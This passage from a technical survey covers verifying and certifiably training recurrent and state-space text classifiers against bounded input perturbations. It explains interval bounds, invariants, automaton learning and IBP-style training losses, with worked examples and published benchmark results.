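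Some predictions failed. The bounds on LSTMs and GRUs did not become ten times looser as context length grew, perhaps because their boxes had already reached their maximum width. CROWN completed only 5 of 30 planned calculations on Mamba, and two predictions about the computing resources it would need were wrong. For the networks with real decays, one statistic missed the criterion for testing whether the loss of margin grew in proportion to ε.

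### The steady state of one channel

For a channel with decay between 0 and 1, a verifier can find the limit of the box without running through an infinitely long sequence. Suppose $a$ has midpoint $a^c$, radius $a^r$ and upper end $a^{hi}$, while $u$ has midpoint $u^c$ and radius $u^r$. If the old state lies within $r$ of a centre $c$, then

$$ah+u-(a^cc+u^c)=(a-a^c)c+a(h-c)+(u-u^c).$$

The three terms on the right are at most $a^r|c|$, $a^{hi}r$ and $u^r$ in absolute value. The new centre and radius are therefore

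$$c'=a^cc+u^c,\qquad r'=a^{hi}r+a^r|c|+u^r.$$

At a steady state, neither value changes. Setting $c'=c$ and $r'=r$ gives

$$c^*=\frac{u^c}{1-a^c},\qquad r^*=\frac{a^r|c^*|+u^r}{1-a^{hi}}.$$

For example, let $a$ lie in [0.88, 0.92] and $u$ in [0.09, 0.11]. Then

$$c^*=\frac{0.10}{1-0.90}=1,\qquad r^*=\frac{0.02\cdot1+0.01}{1-0.92}=0.375.$$

The box is [0.625, 1.375]. Once the state is inside, no permitted input can move it out. For instance, the largest possible next state from the upper end is $0.92\cdot1.375+0.11=1.375$.

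If the coefficients stay constant, the state approaches $u/(1-a)$, which ranges from $0.09/0.12=0.75$ to $0.11/0.08=1.375$. Letting the coefficients vary over time does not widen this range of limits. The upper end of the box is therefore exact, but the lower end is 0.125 too low because the formula uses the largest decay, 0.92, to compute the radius in both directions, while the lowest state comes from a decay of 0.88.

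Using the interval's endpoints directly would give the exact range here. Xie and Alanwar use centres and radii instead because the centre does not depend on the radius, which makes the limit easy to calculate. The extra error at each step is at most the product of two radii, so it is negligible for small perturbations.

Channels with long memories are difficult because the denominator shrinks as the upper decay approaches 1. In the example, an uncertainty of 0.03 per step grows 12.5 times, to 0.375. With an upper decay of 0.999, the multiplier would be 1,000. In Mamba and minGRU, a slower decay also reduces the new contribution, which keeps the result bounded, though the bound can still be large.

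### Repeated contexts of any length

Xie and Alanwar extend this calculation to a passage repeated any number of times before a review. The attacker may change each copy differently. The verifier composes the updates for one copy and solves for the box that the composed update maps to itself. The resulting boxes at each position become the inputs to the next layer. After the last layer, the verifier bounds the scores for an infinitely long context. The amount of computation depends on the length of one copy.

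These bounds may not hold for a finite context. The channel in the example starts at zero, and after one token its state lies in [0.09, 0.11], far outside the steady-state box. If a classifier gives the correct label only when the state exceeds 0.5, the steady-state box certifies its prediction for an infinite context, but its prediction after one token is wrong.

A certificate for every number of copies has to include the states on the way to the limit. Starting from zero, the centre after $k$ copies is

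$$c_k=(1-\pi^k)c^*,$$

where π is the product of the midpoint decays over one copy. Every centre therefore lies between zero and $c^*$. Xie and Alanwar also find a single radius large enough for all of them. The verifier encloses the entire path in one box and starts reading the review from there. It includes zero as well, to cover a review without any added context.

If the repeated passage is one token long, the box in the example is [−0.275, 1.375]. Its width is 1.65, compared with 0.75 for the steady state alone. Even if the attacker changed nothing, the box would still span 0 to 1, because the clean state moves between those values as the context grows.

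This explains the poor results on ordinarily trained networks. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the infinite-context certificate succeeded on 84% to 93.5% of documents for the networks with real decays, while the certificate for every number of copies succeeded on at most 0.5%. In Mamba and minGRU, some channels changed so slowly that the path from zero to the limit was very long. Even with no perturbation, their bounds were useless on 87.5% to 99.5% of documents. For S4D the bounds were finite, but the median lower bound on the margin was between −16,100 and −33,900.

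The higher figure for infinite contexts can also be misleading. When Xie and Alanwar allowed synonym substitutions, every second-layer channel in their normally trained Mamba and minGRU networks needed more than 100 million tokens to approach its limiting box. With clean inputs, no channel had a time constant above 4,096 tokens. The wide gate intervals made these channels appear to lose almost no information over time.

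For many uses, limiting the number of copies would make more sense. In the one-token example, allowing up to five copies gives a box of about [0.01, 0.56] for the states after each copy, much smaller than the box for every length. Xie and Alanwar derived a certificate with such a limit but did not implement it. They did train networks with the unlimited certificate, which greatly increased the share of documents it covered.

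In these models, the influence of earlier words eventually fades, so two reviews with different labels produce nearly identical scores when the same long passage is added after each. Xie and Alanwar prove that no certificate can guarantee both labels for every length of added text. A certificate can only cover added text up to some limit.

### Proving a bound by induction

A verifier can also avoid processing every time step by finding an invariant, a condition on the state that remains true after each update. The steady-state box is one example. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, look for invariants whose bounds grow linearly with time.

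Their illustration is a network with one hidden unit,

$$h_t=\max(0,h_{t-1}+x_t),\qquad -3\le x_t\le3,\qquad h_0=0.$$

We can prove that the state cannot reach 16 within five steps by using the invariant $h_t\le3t$. It holds at the start, and if $h_{t-1}\le3(t-1)$, then adding an input of at most 3 gives $h_t\le3t$. The invariant therefore holds at every step, so the state is at most 15 after five steps.

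To automate this argument, Jacoby and colleagues build a feed-forward network that represents an arbitrary time step. They assume the old state satisfies the invariant and use an ordinary neural-network verifier to check whether the new state does too. If the check fails, the program tries a weaker bound. If the invariant holds but does not prove the required property, the program tries a stronger one.

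For a single hidden unit, binary search finds a suitable slope. With several hidden units, tightening one bound can invalidate another, so an integer-programming solver chooses all the slopes together. The solver has to include every time step up to a chosen maximum, but it handles one layer at a time and was never the slowest part in the paper's tests.

On a small speaker-recognition network, the method verified a sequence of 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool that copied the network for each step did not finish within 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues then ran 2,850 queries on six larger networks with 2 to 20 time steps, allowing an ℓ∞ change of 0.01 at every step. They proved 1,919 (67%) and got no answer on the rest. The median query took 5.39 seconds.

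Each query tested only whether the second-highest-scoring label could overtake the predicted one. The networks distinguish 20 speakers, so a full robustness certificate would have to rule out the other 18 labels too. The tests also used artificial recordings that repeated the same input at every step, and each recurrent layer had at most eight hidden units.

Linear invariants become less useful over time because a network's state usually levels off while the bound keeps rising. For the channel with decay in [0.88, 0.92], the smallest valid upper bound of this form is $0.11t$. After 100 steps it allows a state of 11, although the true state never exceeds 1.375. Jacoby and colleagues proved fewer properties for longer sequences and attributed this to the loosening bound. Their method handles vanilla RNNs with ReLU activations, and they left LSTMs and GRUs to later work.

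### Learning an automaton from the network

In *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2021) learn a finite automaton that approximates the network, instead of bounding the cell. They treat the network as a program that accepts or rejects strings from a finite alphabet. The automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each letter, so standard algorithms can check its behaviour on strings of every length.

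The user supplies another automaton that describes which strings the network may accept. The method then repeats the following steps:

1. It asks the network to classify selected strings and uses the answers to build an automaton.
2. It checks whether this automaton accepts any forbidden string.
3. If so, it gives that string to the network. If the network accepts it too, the method has found a genuine error. Otherwise, it uses the disagreement to improve the automaton.
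4. If the automaton accepts no forbidden string, the method samples random strings to look for ones that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. A disagreement leads to another round, while a successful test ends the search.

The procedure may never finish, because a recurrent network can behave in ways that no finite automaton matches. Any error it reports is certain to be real. A report of success is weaker than a certificate, because it only establishes, with a chosen level of confidence, that a randomly drawn string has less than a chosen probability of violating the property.

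The probability also depends on the distribution from which the strings are drawn. Khmelnitsky and colleagues define robustness using a distribution over all strings, which makes the condition too easy to satisfy for a single long input. For a 50-letter string over a two-letter alphabet, about 2.4 million strings differ from it in at most five places, but a uniformly drawn 50-letter string has only about a two-in-a-billion chance of being one of them. A network that misclassified all of them would still pass a test with a permitted error of 1%. The permitted error is meaningful only if the test samples from the neighbourhood itself, as the purely statistical methods in Khmelnitsky and colleagues' experiments did.

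The method is more useful for finding errors. In a longer journal version, Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested 138 specifications on LSTMs trained to recognise random automata. Their method took 21 seconds on average and found errors in 109 cases. Random testing found errors in 122 but took 92 seconds, and its error strings averaged 111 letters, compared with 11 for their method. A third approach, which learns the whole automaton before checking it, took 444 seconds and found errors in only 30 cases.

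A short misclassified string can lead to longer ones. One network wrongly accepted "abcee", and the letters "abce" formed a loop in the learned automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated those letters between 1 and 100 times before the final "e", and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They found similar families for 81 of the 109 errors. When an interval calculation fails on a long sequence, it doesn't produce a misclassified string like these.

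They also tested robustness on strings of 50 to 500 letters with up to five changes. On two simple artificial languages, their method averaged 15.7 seconds, compared with 24.0 and 32.5 seconds for two forms of random sampling. On two more realistic tasks, a communication protocol and an online shop, it usually took between 10 and 20 seconds, while the sampling times grew with string length. All these networks had reached 100% accuracy and passed every robustness test, so the results are better evidence that the method is fast on easy cases than that it can tell robust networks from fragile ones.

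The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for LSTMs and GRUs without new relaxations. But its inputs must be sequences of symbols, so it can handle changes such as inserted or replaced letters. An ℓp change to a sound signal or word embedding can take infinitely many values and still requires bounding the network's calculations.

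## Turning certified bounds into a training loss

When a network is hard to certify, one remedy is to train a different network that is easier to bound. Certified training does this by improving both the bounds and the fit to the data. The bounds are functions of the weights, so the usual gradient methods can optimize them too.

### From score bounds to a loss

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, set out a procedure that later methods build on. For each training example with correct label $c$, the program does the following:

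1. It runs the network on the clean input to get the ordinary scores $y$.
2. It propagates the perturbation set through the network to get a lower and an upper bound for every score.
3. It forms a vector of worst-case scores $\hat y$ from the lower bound of the correct label and the upper bounds of all the others.
4. It computes the loss on both vectors and mixes the two results.

The loss is the cross-entropy, which is small when the correct score is far above its rivals:

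$$\ell(y,c)=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne c}e^{\,y_i-y_c}\Big),\qquad L=\kappa\,\ell(y,c)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat y,c).$$

Here κ is the weight on the clean loss. Some papers use κ to weight the worst-case loss instead, so a published value is hard to interpret without the paper's loss formula.

In the two-unit network, the clean scores are −0.964 and 1.995, and the second label is correct. Its lead of 2.959 gives a clean loss of $\ln(1+e^{-2.959})\approx0.051$. The worst-case scores under an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 1 are 0 and 1.762, which give a loss of about 0.159. With κ = 1/2, the training loss is about 0.105.

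No permitted attack can produce a loss above the worst-case loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences $y_i-y_c$ and rises with each of them. The worst-case loss replaces each difference with an upper bound that holds for every permitted input, so it is at least as large as the loss at any of those inputs. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, state the two properties this argument requires of a loss: adding the same number to every score must not change it, and it must increase with each rival's score relative to the correct one. Squared error on the raw scores fails because it also penalises the correct class's score for being too high.

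A worst-case loss below $\ln2\approx0.693$ certifies the example, because every exponential in the sum is then below 1. The converse holds only for two labels. With ten labels, a certified example can have a worst-case loss of almost $\ln10\approx2.303$, so the average loss is a poor guide to certified accuracy.

Gowal and colleagues also merge the last linear layer with the subtraction of the scores, which is the box version of bounding a difference directly. In the earlier example, where $y_1=3e$ and $y_2=1+3e$, suppose $e$ is a hidden unit and the second label is correct. Bounding the scores separately then gives a loss of 5.007, while the merged calculation gives 0.313. Training with the separate bounds would shrink weights that do no harm.

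### What the worst-case loss rewards

This training differs from ordinary training even for a single weight. If an input coordinate has clean value $x$ and weight $w$, it contributes at least $wx-\varepsilon|w|$ to a pre-activation. For positive $w$, the derivative of this lower bound is $x-\varepsilon$, so a larger weight raises the bound only if the clean value exceeds the perturbation, and otherwise training shrinks the weight.

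Both input coordinates of the two-unit network have absolute value 1, the same as ε, so small changes to its three nonzero input weights leave the worst-case loss at 0.159. The clean loss would still fall if those weights grew, so only the clean term of the mixture contributes a gradient for them.

### Schedules, warm-up and initial weights

The worst-case loss of the two-unit network is 0.063 at ε = 0.5, 0.159 at ε = 1, 0.581 at ε = 1.5 and 1.120 at ε = 2. In a larger network with random weights, the bounds at the full radius may be so wide that the easiest way to reduce the loss is to shrink all the weights, which makes the network give nearly the same scores for every input.

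Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly, a phase called ramp-up, which they found necessary for stable training. They also lower κ from 1 to 1/2, so the network first learns the task from clean data. The final training radius can be larger than the test radius, which they found made robustness carry over better to new data, but the certificate must still use the test radius.

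A warm-up is a period of clean training before ε starts to rise. The original method needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs (passes through the training data). In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up with batch normalisation, special initial weights and a regularisation term. They also dropped the gradual change in κ.

That last simplification seems to have been a mistake. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran an automated search over training settings for image classifiers, with 300 trials per method and benchmark. For IBP, the start and end values of κ were among the most important settings in every case, and more time on the clean loss gave better results. No schedule was best for all datasets. With SABR, a later method that trains on smaller boxes, a longer ramp-up helped on CIFAR-10 and a shorter one helped on Tiny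 ImageNet. Schedules matter for recurrent models too. Xie and Alanwar attribute part of an early failure on Mamba to the schedule.

The special initial weights keep the boxes at a roughly constant size from layer to layer. In a vanilla RNN, doing the same from one time step to the next shrinks the state. Suppose the recurrent matrix is $n\times n$ with independent normal entries of standard deviation $s$. Ignoring the tanh, one step multiplies the box radius by about $0.80\,ns$ and the length of a typical state by about $s\sqrt n$. With 32 units and the common choice $s=1/\sqrt n$, the state keeps its length while the box grows 4.5 times per step. Reducing $s$ until the box stops growing leaves the state with only 22% of its length after each step, so the network starts training with almost no memory.

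### Backpropagation through many time steps

Computing box bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice. Backpropagation needs the intermediate bounds from every time step, so memory use grows with sequence length. A program can save memory by storing the bounds from only some steps and recomputing the rest during the backward pass.

Zonotopes need far more memory than boxes. For an LSTM with 32 hidden units, a box around the hidden state consists of 64 numbers. If the network reads a 22-word review with 100 coordinates per word, and the attacker may change every word, the zonotope starts with 2,200 error terms for the input. Cert-RNN's joint planes add three more per hidden unit at each step, or 2,112 in total. For one training example, the final hidden state alone has about 138,000 coefficients.

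The gradients of the bounds can also explode when the network's own gradients don't. In the rotating linear network from the discussion of the wrapping effect, the true state shrinks by 15% per step while its box grows by 20%. All four entries of the recurrent matrix have absolute value 0.6, and the box stops growing only if they fall below 0.5. The true state would then shrink by at least 29% per step, so training can make such a network easier to certify by shortening its memory.

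In Mamba and minGRU, training can also lower the loss by the opposite route. Consider a channel with the update

$$h_t=a\,h_{t-1}+(1-a)\,g_t,$$

where $a$ is fixed and each $g_t$ may vary by 0.1 either way. Starting from zero, its box has radius $0.1(1-a^n)$ after $n$ words. With $a=0.9$, the radius is practically 0.1 after 512 words. With $a=0.99999$, it is only 0.0005, although it still approaches 0.1 in a long enough context. Slowing the channel down therefore reduces the worst-case loss on 512-word documents without improving the bound for an unlimited context.

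Xie and Alanwar prove that any worst-case loss computed on inputs of limited length has this blind spot in Mamba and minGRU. Their version of S4D avoids it because its new contribution has no factor of $1-a$. They propose computing the loss from the steady-state box or from the certificate for every number of copies. Another option is to cap the number of steps a channel takes to forget at well below the length of the training documents.

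### Why looser bounds often train better

A tighter bound is better for certifying a finished network, but training with the loosest bound often gives the best results. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) trained the same convolutional network on handwritten digits with five relaxations, at ε = 0.3. The tightness score measures how well each relaxation certifies an ordinarily trained network over a range of radii.

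| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training | Loss changes continuously with the weights | Low sensitivity to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (boxes) | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox (boxes with some dependence) | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ (zonotopes) | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN (linear bounds) | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

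The hBox relaxation is always tighter than boxes, but training with it gives a worse network. A perfect optimiser would not produce this result. Any example certified with boxes is also certified with hBox for the same weights, so the best weights for hBox certify at least as many examples as the best weights for boxes. The problem must therefore be how gradient descent searches for the weights.

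Jovanović and colleagues explain it with the last two columns. CROWN's loss can jump because its lower line for a ReLU switches between two choices. Suppose a ReLU's input ranges over $[w-1,w+1]$ and we add 1 to its output. When $w$ is just below zero, the lower line is flat at 0 and the bound is 1. When $w$ is just above zero, the lower line is the input itself and the bound drops to about 0, although the true minimum is still 1. The gradient doesn't reflect this drop because it describes only the slope at the current point.

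Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound can become as a function of the first layer's weights. The bound is piecewise linear for boxes, but for DeepZ and CROWN it is a ratio of polynomials, because the slope of each bounding line depends on the earlier bounds. With three linear layers of 100 units, the polynomials can have degrees up to 60,000. Such a loss can have many local minima and saddle points where training gets stuck.

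The best test of the continuity account used deliberately loosened boxes. One version widened each interval by a constant 1 before every ReLU and reached 80.0%. Other versions widened it by at most 1, but the amount jumped as the bounds changed. These versions were strictly tighter, yet the one with the most frequent jumps reached only 57.0%. The one with very few jumps reached 81.8%, because its extra tightness outweighed the effect of the jumps.

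The paradox has exceptions. CROWN-IBP slightly beat boxes on one clothing-image network, 41.1% to 40.4%, and it often does better than boxes when training gradually switches from its bounds to box bounds. Removing one defect from the tighter relaxations usually introduced another, so none of the repaired versions beat boxes.

The analysis covers feed-forward ReLU networks, and only part of it applies to Cert-RNN's bounds. The parallel lines for tanh change smoothly with the ends of the range, so they cause no jumps. The nine cases for gate products could cause jumps wherever two neighbouring cases give different bounds at their shared boundary. Sensitivity is likely to be a problem because the lines at each time step depend on the ranges from all the earlier steps.

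### How interval training changes a network

Training with boxes also changes the network so that the boxes fit its outputs more closely. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define tightness as the width of the smallest possible output box divided by the width of the box that IBP computes, so a tightness of 1 means that IBP adds no extra width. For two linear layers, the ratio compares the row sums of $|W_2W_1|$, where positive and negative contributions can cancel, with those of $|W_2|\,|W_1|$, where they cannot.

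With random initial weights and 500 hidden units between two linear layers, the tightness is only 0.056. It falls inversely with the square root of the number of hidden units and exponentially with depth. Rescaling the weights doesn't help, because it changes both interval widths by the same factor.

Each time step in a recurrent network acts as another layer. In the rotating network, the tightness of the recurrent part halves every two steps, from 0.5 after two steps to 0.25 after four and about 0.06 after eight. A designer can limit this loss of tightness in an image classifier by making the network shallow, but can't control the length of the reviews that a recurrent network processes.

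IBP is exact for two linear layers only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If none of the weights are zero, one can choose only 199 of the 10,000 signs in a 100-by-100 product matrix, and those determine the rest. Training that pushes a network toward this condition also restricts what the network can compute.

Mao and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. Adversarial training, which uses inputs found by an attack instead of bounds, gave 81.2% ordinary accuracy and a tightness of 0.001. IBP gave 63.0% ordinary accuracy, a tightness of 0.803 and 51.3% certified accuracy. SABR gave 75.6% ordinary accuracy, a tightness of 0.182 and 57.7% certified accuracy, so good certified accuracy did not require very tight bounds at this radius. At 8/255, SABR's tightness rose to 0.950, and its certified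 accuracy was 31.2%, almost the same as IBP's 31.0%.

### What interval analysis cannot prove

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that training cannot remove some limits of interval analysis. In one example, the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line have negative, positive and negative labels. A ReLU network can classify them so that each point is robust to every change smaller than 1, half the distance between neighbouring points. But there is no ReLU network for which interval analysis can prove this robustness at every radius below 1.

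The function $f(x)=1-|x|$ gives the right label throughout. A ReLU network can compute it as

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

When $x$ lies in $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$, interval arithmetic gives each ReLU the range $[0,\varepsilon]$ and assumes both can equal $\varepsilon$ at the same time. The resulting lower bound is $1-2\varepsilon$, whereas the true minimum is $1-\varepsilon$, so interval arithmetic certifies the middle point only up to a radius of 0.5.

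Baader, Mirman and Vechev had already proved in 2020 that networks with arbitrarily precise interval bounds can approximate any continuous function. This is compatible with the impossibility result, whose proof requires one network to work for every radius up to the midpoint between neighbouring points. A practical certificate uses one fixed radius, usually well below that limit.

A stronger limit applies to networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the points are 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each. For nine or more points, interval analysis cannot certify any such network at a radius of 0.5. Mirman and colleagues write that their theorems extend to monotone bounded activations, which would include the tanh of an unrolled vanilla RNN, but they give no separate proof. An LSTM also multiplies varying quantities together, which their definition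 of a network does not allow.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that, under certain conditions, IBP training reaches zero worst-case error on the training data with high probability. The proof applies to a very wide two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer is trained. It also assumes two labels, infinitely small training steps, and training inputs that never become parallel under any permitted change.

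The perturbation must also be tiny. The limit on its size has $d^{2.5}n^3$ in the denominator, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of coordinates in each. For 1,000 examples with 100 coordinates each, that factor is $10^{14}$. The theorem doesn't cover weights shared across time steps or guarantee accuracy on new inputs.

### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Later methods still use boxes but reduce their influence. SABR runs an attack to find a harmful input, then propagates a smaller box of radius $\lambda\varepsilon$, centred as close to that input as possible while staying inside the perturbation set.

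In the two-unit network, the worst input is (0, 0). With λ = 1/2, SABR uses the box [0, 1] × [−1, 0], which has a quarter of the area of the full set. The worst-case loss is still 0.159 because the worst input is a corner of the smaller box. In general, however, the attack may miss the worst input, so SABR's loss is not a guaranteed upper bound, and a verifier must check the full perturbation set after training.

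De Palma and colleagues mix the result of an attack with the IBP bounds directly. CC-IBP mixes the score differences and then computes the loss, while MTL-IBP computes both losses and then mixes them:

$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Suppose there are two labels, the correct one leads by 1 under the attack, and IBP guarantees only that its lead is at least −1. With α = 1/2, CC-IBP averages the two leads to 0, which gives a loss of 0.693. MTL-IBP instead averages the losses for the two leads, 0.313 and 1.313, which gives 0.813. Both methods reduce to adversarial training at α = 0 and to IBP training at α = 1.

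De Palma and colleagues found that choosing α to make the training loss match the true worst-case loss more closely did not necessarily improve the results. They attribute the methods' success to being able to tune α over the whole range between the two extremes.

### Training on a whole output set

DiffAI, an earlier method, uses zonotopes in training but reduces each one to a single worst-case output. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) keep the whole zonotope. Their loss uses the output zonotope's position to train for accuracy and its size to train for robustness. Each possible output has its own gradient, and together these gradients can pull the zonotope toward its centre.

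This directly rewards small output sets, which a fast verifier can handle without splitting the problem into cases. But some of the variation it removes is harmless. In the two-unit network's zonotope, the wrong label's score can fall from its clean value of −0.96 to −1.54. Limiting that drop would shrink the set without making the prediction safer.

Koller and colleagues define the method for feed-forward networks. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) also uses zonotopes to train and verify a network simultaneously. The network's output serves as evidence that a system changing over time stays out of unsafe states, but the network itself is not a recurrent classifier.

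### The methods in 2026

According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods for certified training are based on IBP, which uses box bounds.

Kaulen and colleagues compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP over the whole trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. At small radii, SABR was best for high ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for the strongest guarantees. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods gave broadly similar results, and plain IBP was still among the best when ordinary accuracy mattered more. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% of test images at that radius in 2018. Mao and colleagues later reached only 35.0% with a double-width SABR network.

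Even these figures may be too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images instead, every method gave worse trade-offs on the test set.

Training with bounds has been tested less widely on recurrent networks. Jia and colleagues trained LSTMs with box bounds, Du and colleagues trained vanilla RNNs with Cert-RNN's bounds, and Zhang and colleagues trained with InterZono. Xie and Alanwar used IBP on Mamba, minGRU and S4D models. The comparisons of SABR and the mixed losses described here all use feed-forward image classifiers. *Position* (2025) describes bound-based methods as heavily limited in the architectures they covered until very recently, although POPQORN computed bounds for LSTMs and GRUs in 2019.

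SABR needs only an attack and a way to propagate boxes, and both exist for LSTMs. Its smaller boxes may help less on long sequences, though. In Xie and Alanwar's constructed LSTM, a smaller starting box delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

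## What certified training has achieved for recurrent models

Certified training has produced recurrent text classifiers that verifiers can certify on more than half of their test inputs. When the same kinds of network are trained ordinarily, verifiers can usually certify almost no inputs. Certified training may have made the networks harder to fool, or made already robust networks easier to certify. Certified accuracy alone cannot separate these two effects, but some studies also measured robustness in other ways.

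### Training LSTMs against synonyms

Jia and colleagues trained bidirectional LSTMs with IBP in 2019, two years before Du and colleagues proposed training with Cert-RNN's bounds. The networks label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker may replace any or all of the words in a review, each with one of up to eight near neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. The median review has about $10^{31}$ permitted versions.

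Jia and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 reviews. Their attack is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate reviews to find one that the network misclassifies.

| Network | Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | Random substitutions added to the data | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |
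| Bag of words | IBP | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Convolutional network | IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews on which a network is truly robust lies between the two percentages in its row. For the LSTM, that share was at most 6.9% after ordinary training and at least 63.0% after IBP training, an increase of at least 56 percentage points.

Even so, the LSTM did worse than the bag-of-words network, which averages the word vectors and ignores their order. Jia and colleagues suggest that bounds on recurrent networks may loosen over long chains of calculation. If that is the reason, the loose bounds hurt the LSTM during training. The trained LSTM's certified accuracy is only 1.7 points below its accuracy under attack, so a tighter verifier could add no more than that.

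Certified training also lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. In a later comparison by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, a bidirectional LSTM trained with the same method reached 76.8%. An epoch of IBP training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one.

Much of the method's success depends on where it draws the boxes. The network passes each fixed word vector through a learned linear layer and a ReLU, then draws a box around the outputs for the permitted synonyms. In the earlier example with "good", "fine" and "great", the box allowed the lead to fall by 0.7, although the worst real word lowered it by only 0.2. If the learned layer outputs the sum of the two coordinates, the three words become 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9, and the box allows a fall of exactly 0.2. Jia and colleagues reached 72.5% certified accuracy on their development data with a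 convolutional network that drew the boxes after the learned layer. Without the layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, they could not get above 52.2%.

Replacing a word with a synonym would change nothing if all synonyms had the same vector. This defence would be simpler, but near-synonyms form long chains, and merging every chain would put 19,122 of the vocabulary's 50,000 words into a single class, including both "good" and "terrible".

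Jia and colleagues also deleted every word outside the synonym vocabulary from the reviews. The attacker cannot replace such words, so basing predictions on them could have raised a network's certified accuracy without making it robust in any general sense.

Starting the LSTM's training with full-size boxes instead of small ones reduced certified accuracy on the development data from 62.5% to 43.7% when the weight on the worst-case loss grew during training. The starting size made almost no difference when the weight stayed constant (63.0% against 62.0%).

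To test whether box training destroys memory, Jia and colleagues designed a task in which an LSTM must decide whether the first and last words of a sequence match. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The trained LSTM got certificates on all 1,000 test sequences. This shows that an LSTM can hold a word in memory while its certified bounds stay tight, but the sequences had at most ten words. The result also required 300 hidden units and 50 initial epochs of ordinary training, without which the network got stuck in a poor solution.

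### Linear bounds in LSTM training

Bounds other than boxes have also worked for training LSTMs. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, with a limit of one or six word substitutions. Ordinarily trained LSTMs had a verified accuracy of about 1% or less, while those trained with IBP reached 78.2%.

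Networks did even better when Xu and colleagues combined interval bounds with a backward pass of linear bounds, as CROWN-IBP does. A somewhat tighter bound can therefore help train a recurrent network, as it sometimes does for image networks. However, single sentences are an easy case, and CROWN-IBP failed at 64 steps in Xie and Alanwar's tests.

### Deletions, duplications and an exact check

ARC, a method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, certifies LSTMs against combinations of deleted, duplicated and replaced words. If the attacker may delete up to two words and replace up to two, ARC has to keep up to nine boxes of possible states for each position in the sentence, one for each combination of the number of deletions and replacements used so far. For training, ARC computes the worst-case loss from the box that encloses all the final states.

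With so few edits allowed, they could also run the network on every permitted version of each test sentence and measure the exact share of sentences on which it is robust. Neither an attack nor a certificate can normally provide this figure. The table shows results for LSTMs on SST-2. The examples for adversarial training come from HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose its edits.

| Permitted edits | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified | Exactly robust |
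|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 2 stop words, replace 2 words | Ordinary | 84.6% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| | HotFlip | 84.0% | 4.3% | 74.6% |
| | ARC | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Duplicate 2 words, replace 2 words | Ordinary | 84.6% | 0.5% | 55.1% |
| | HotFlip | 82.5% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| | ARC | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| Delete 2 stop words, duplicate 2 words | Ordinary | 84.6% | 1.2% | 65.2% |
| | HotFlip | 84.4% | 0.0% | 68.7% |
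| | ARC | 82.6% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

Compared with ordinary training, ARC raised certified accuracy by 55 to 68 percentage points, but exact robustness by only 8 to 9 points. The ordinary LSTMs were already robust on most sentences, but the boxes were too loose to prove it. Here, ARC mainly produced networks whose robustness a fast program can prove.

That is still useful, because nobody can test every version of a sentence when the attacker may make more edits. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni allowed the attacker five duplications and five replacements against the network trained for two of each, which gives up to about $10^{10}$ versions of a sentence. ARC certified 41.7% of the test set. Running ARC on the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average on one graphics processor.

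The two goals can also conflict, so the network with the highest certified accuracy may not be the most robust. In one experiment with duplications and replacements, training used boxes only for the replacements and handled duplications by adding altered sentences to the data. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 83.0% and was exactly robust on 65.4% of sentences, both better than with full ARC training. However, its certified accuracy was lower, at 48.8% compared with 55.4% for full ARC training.

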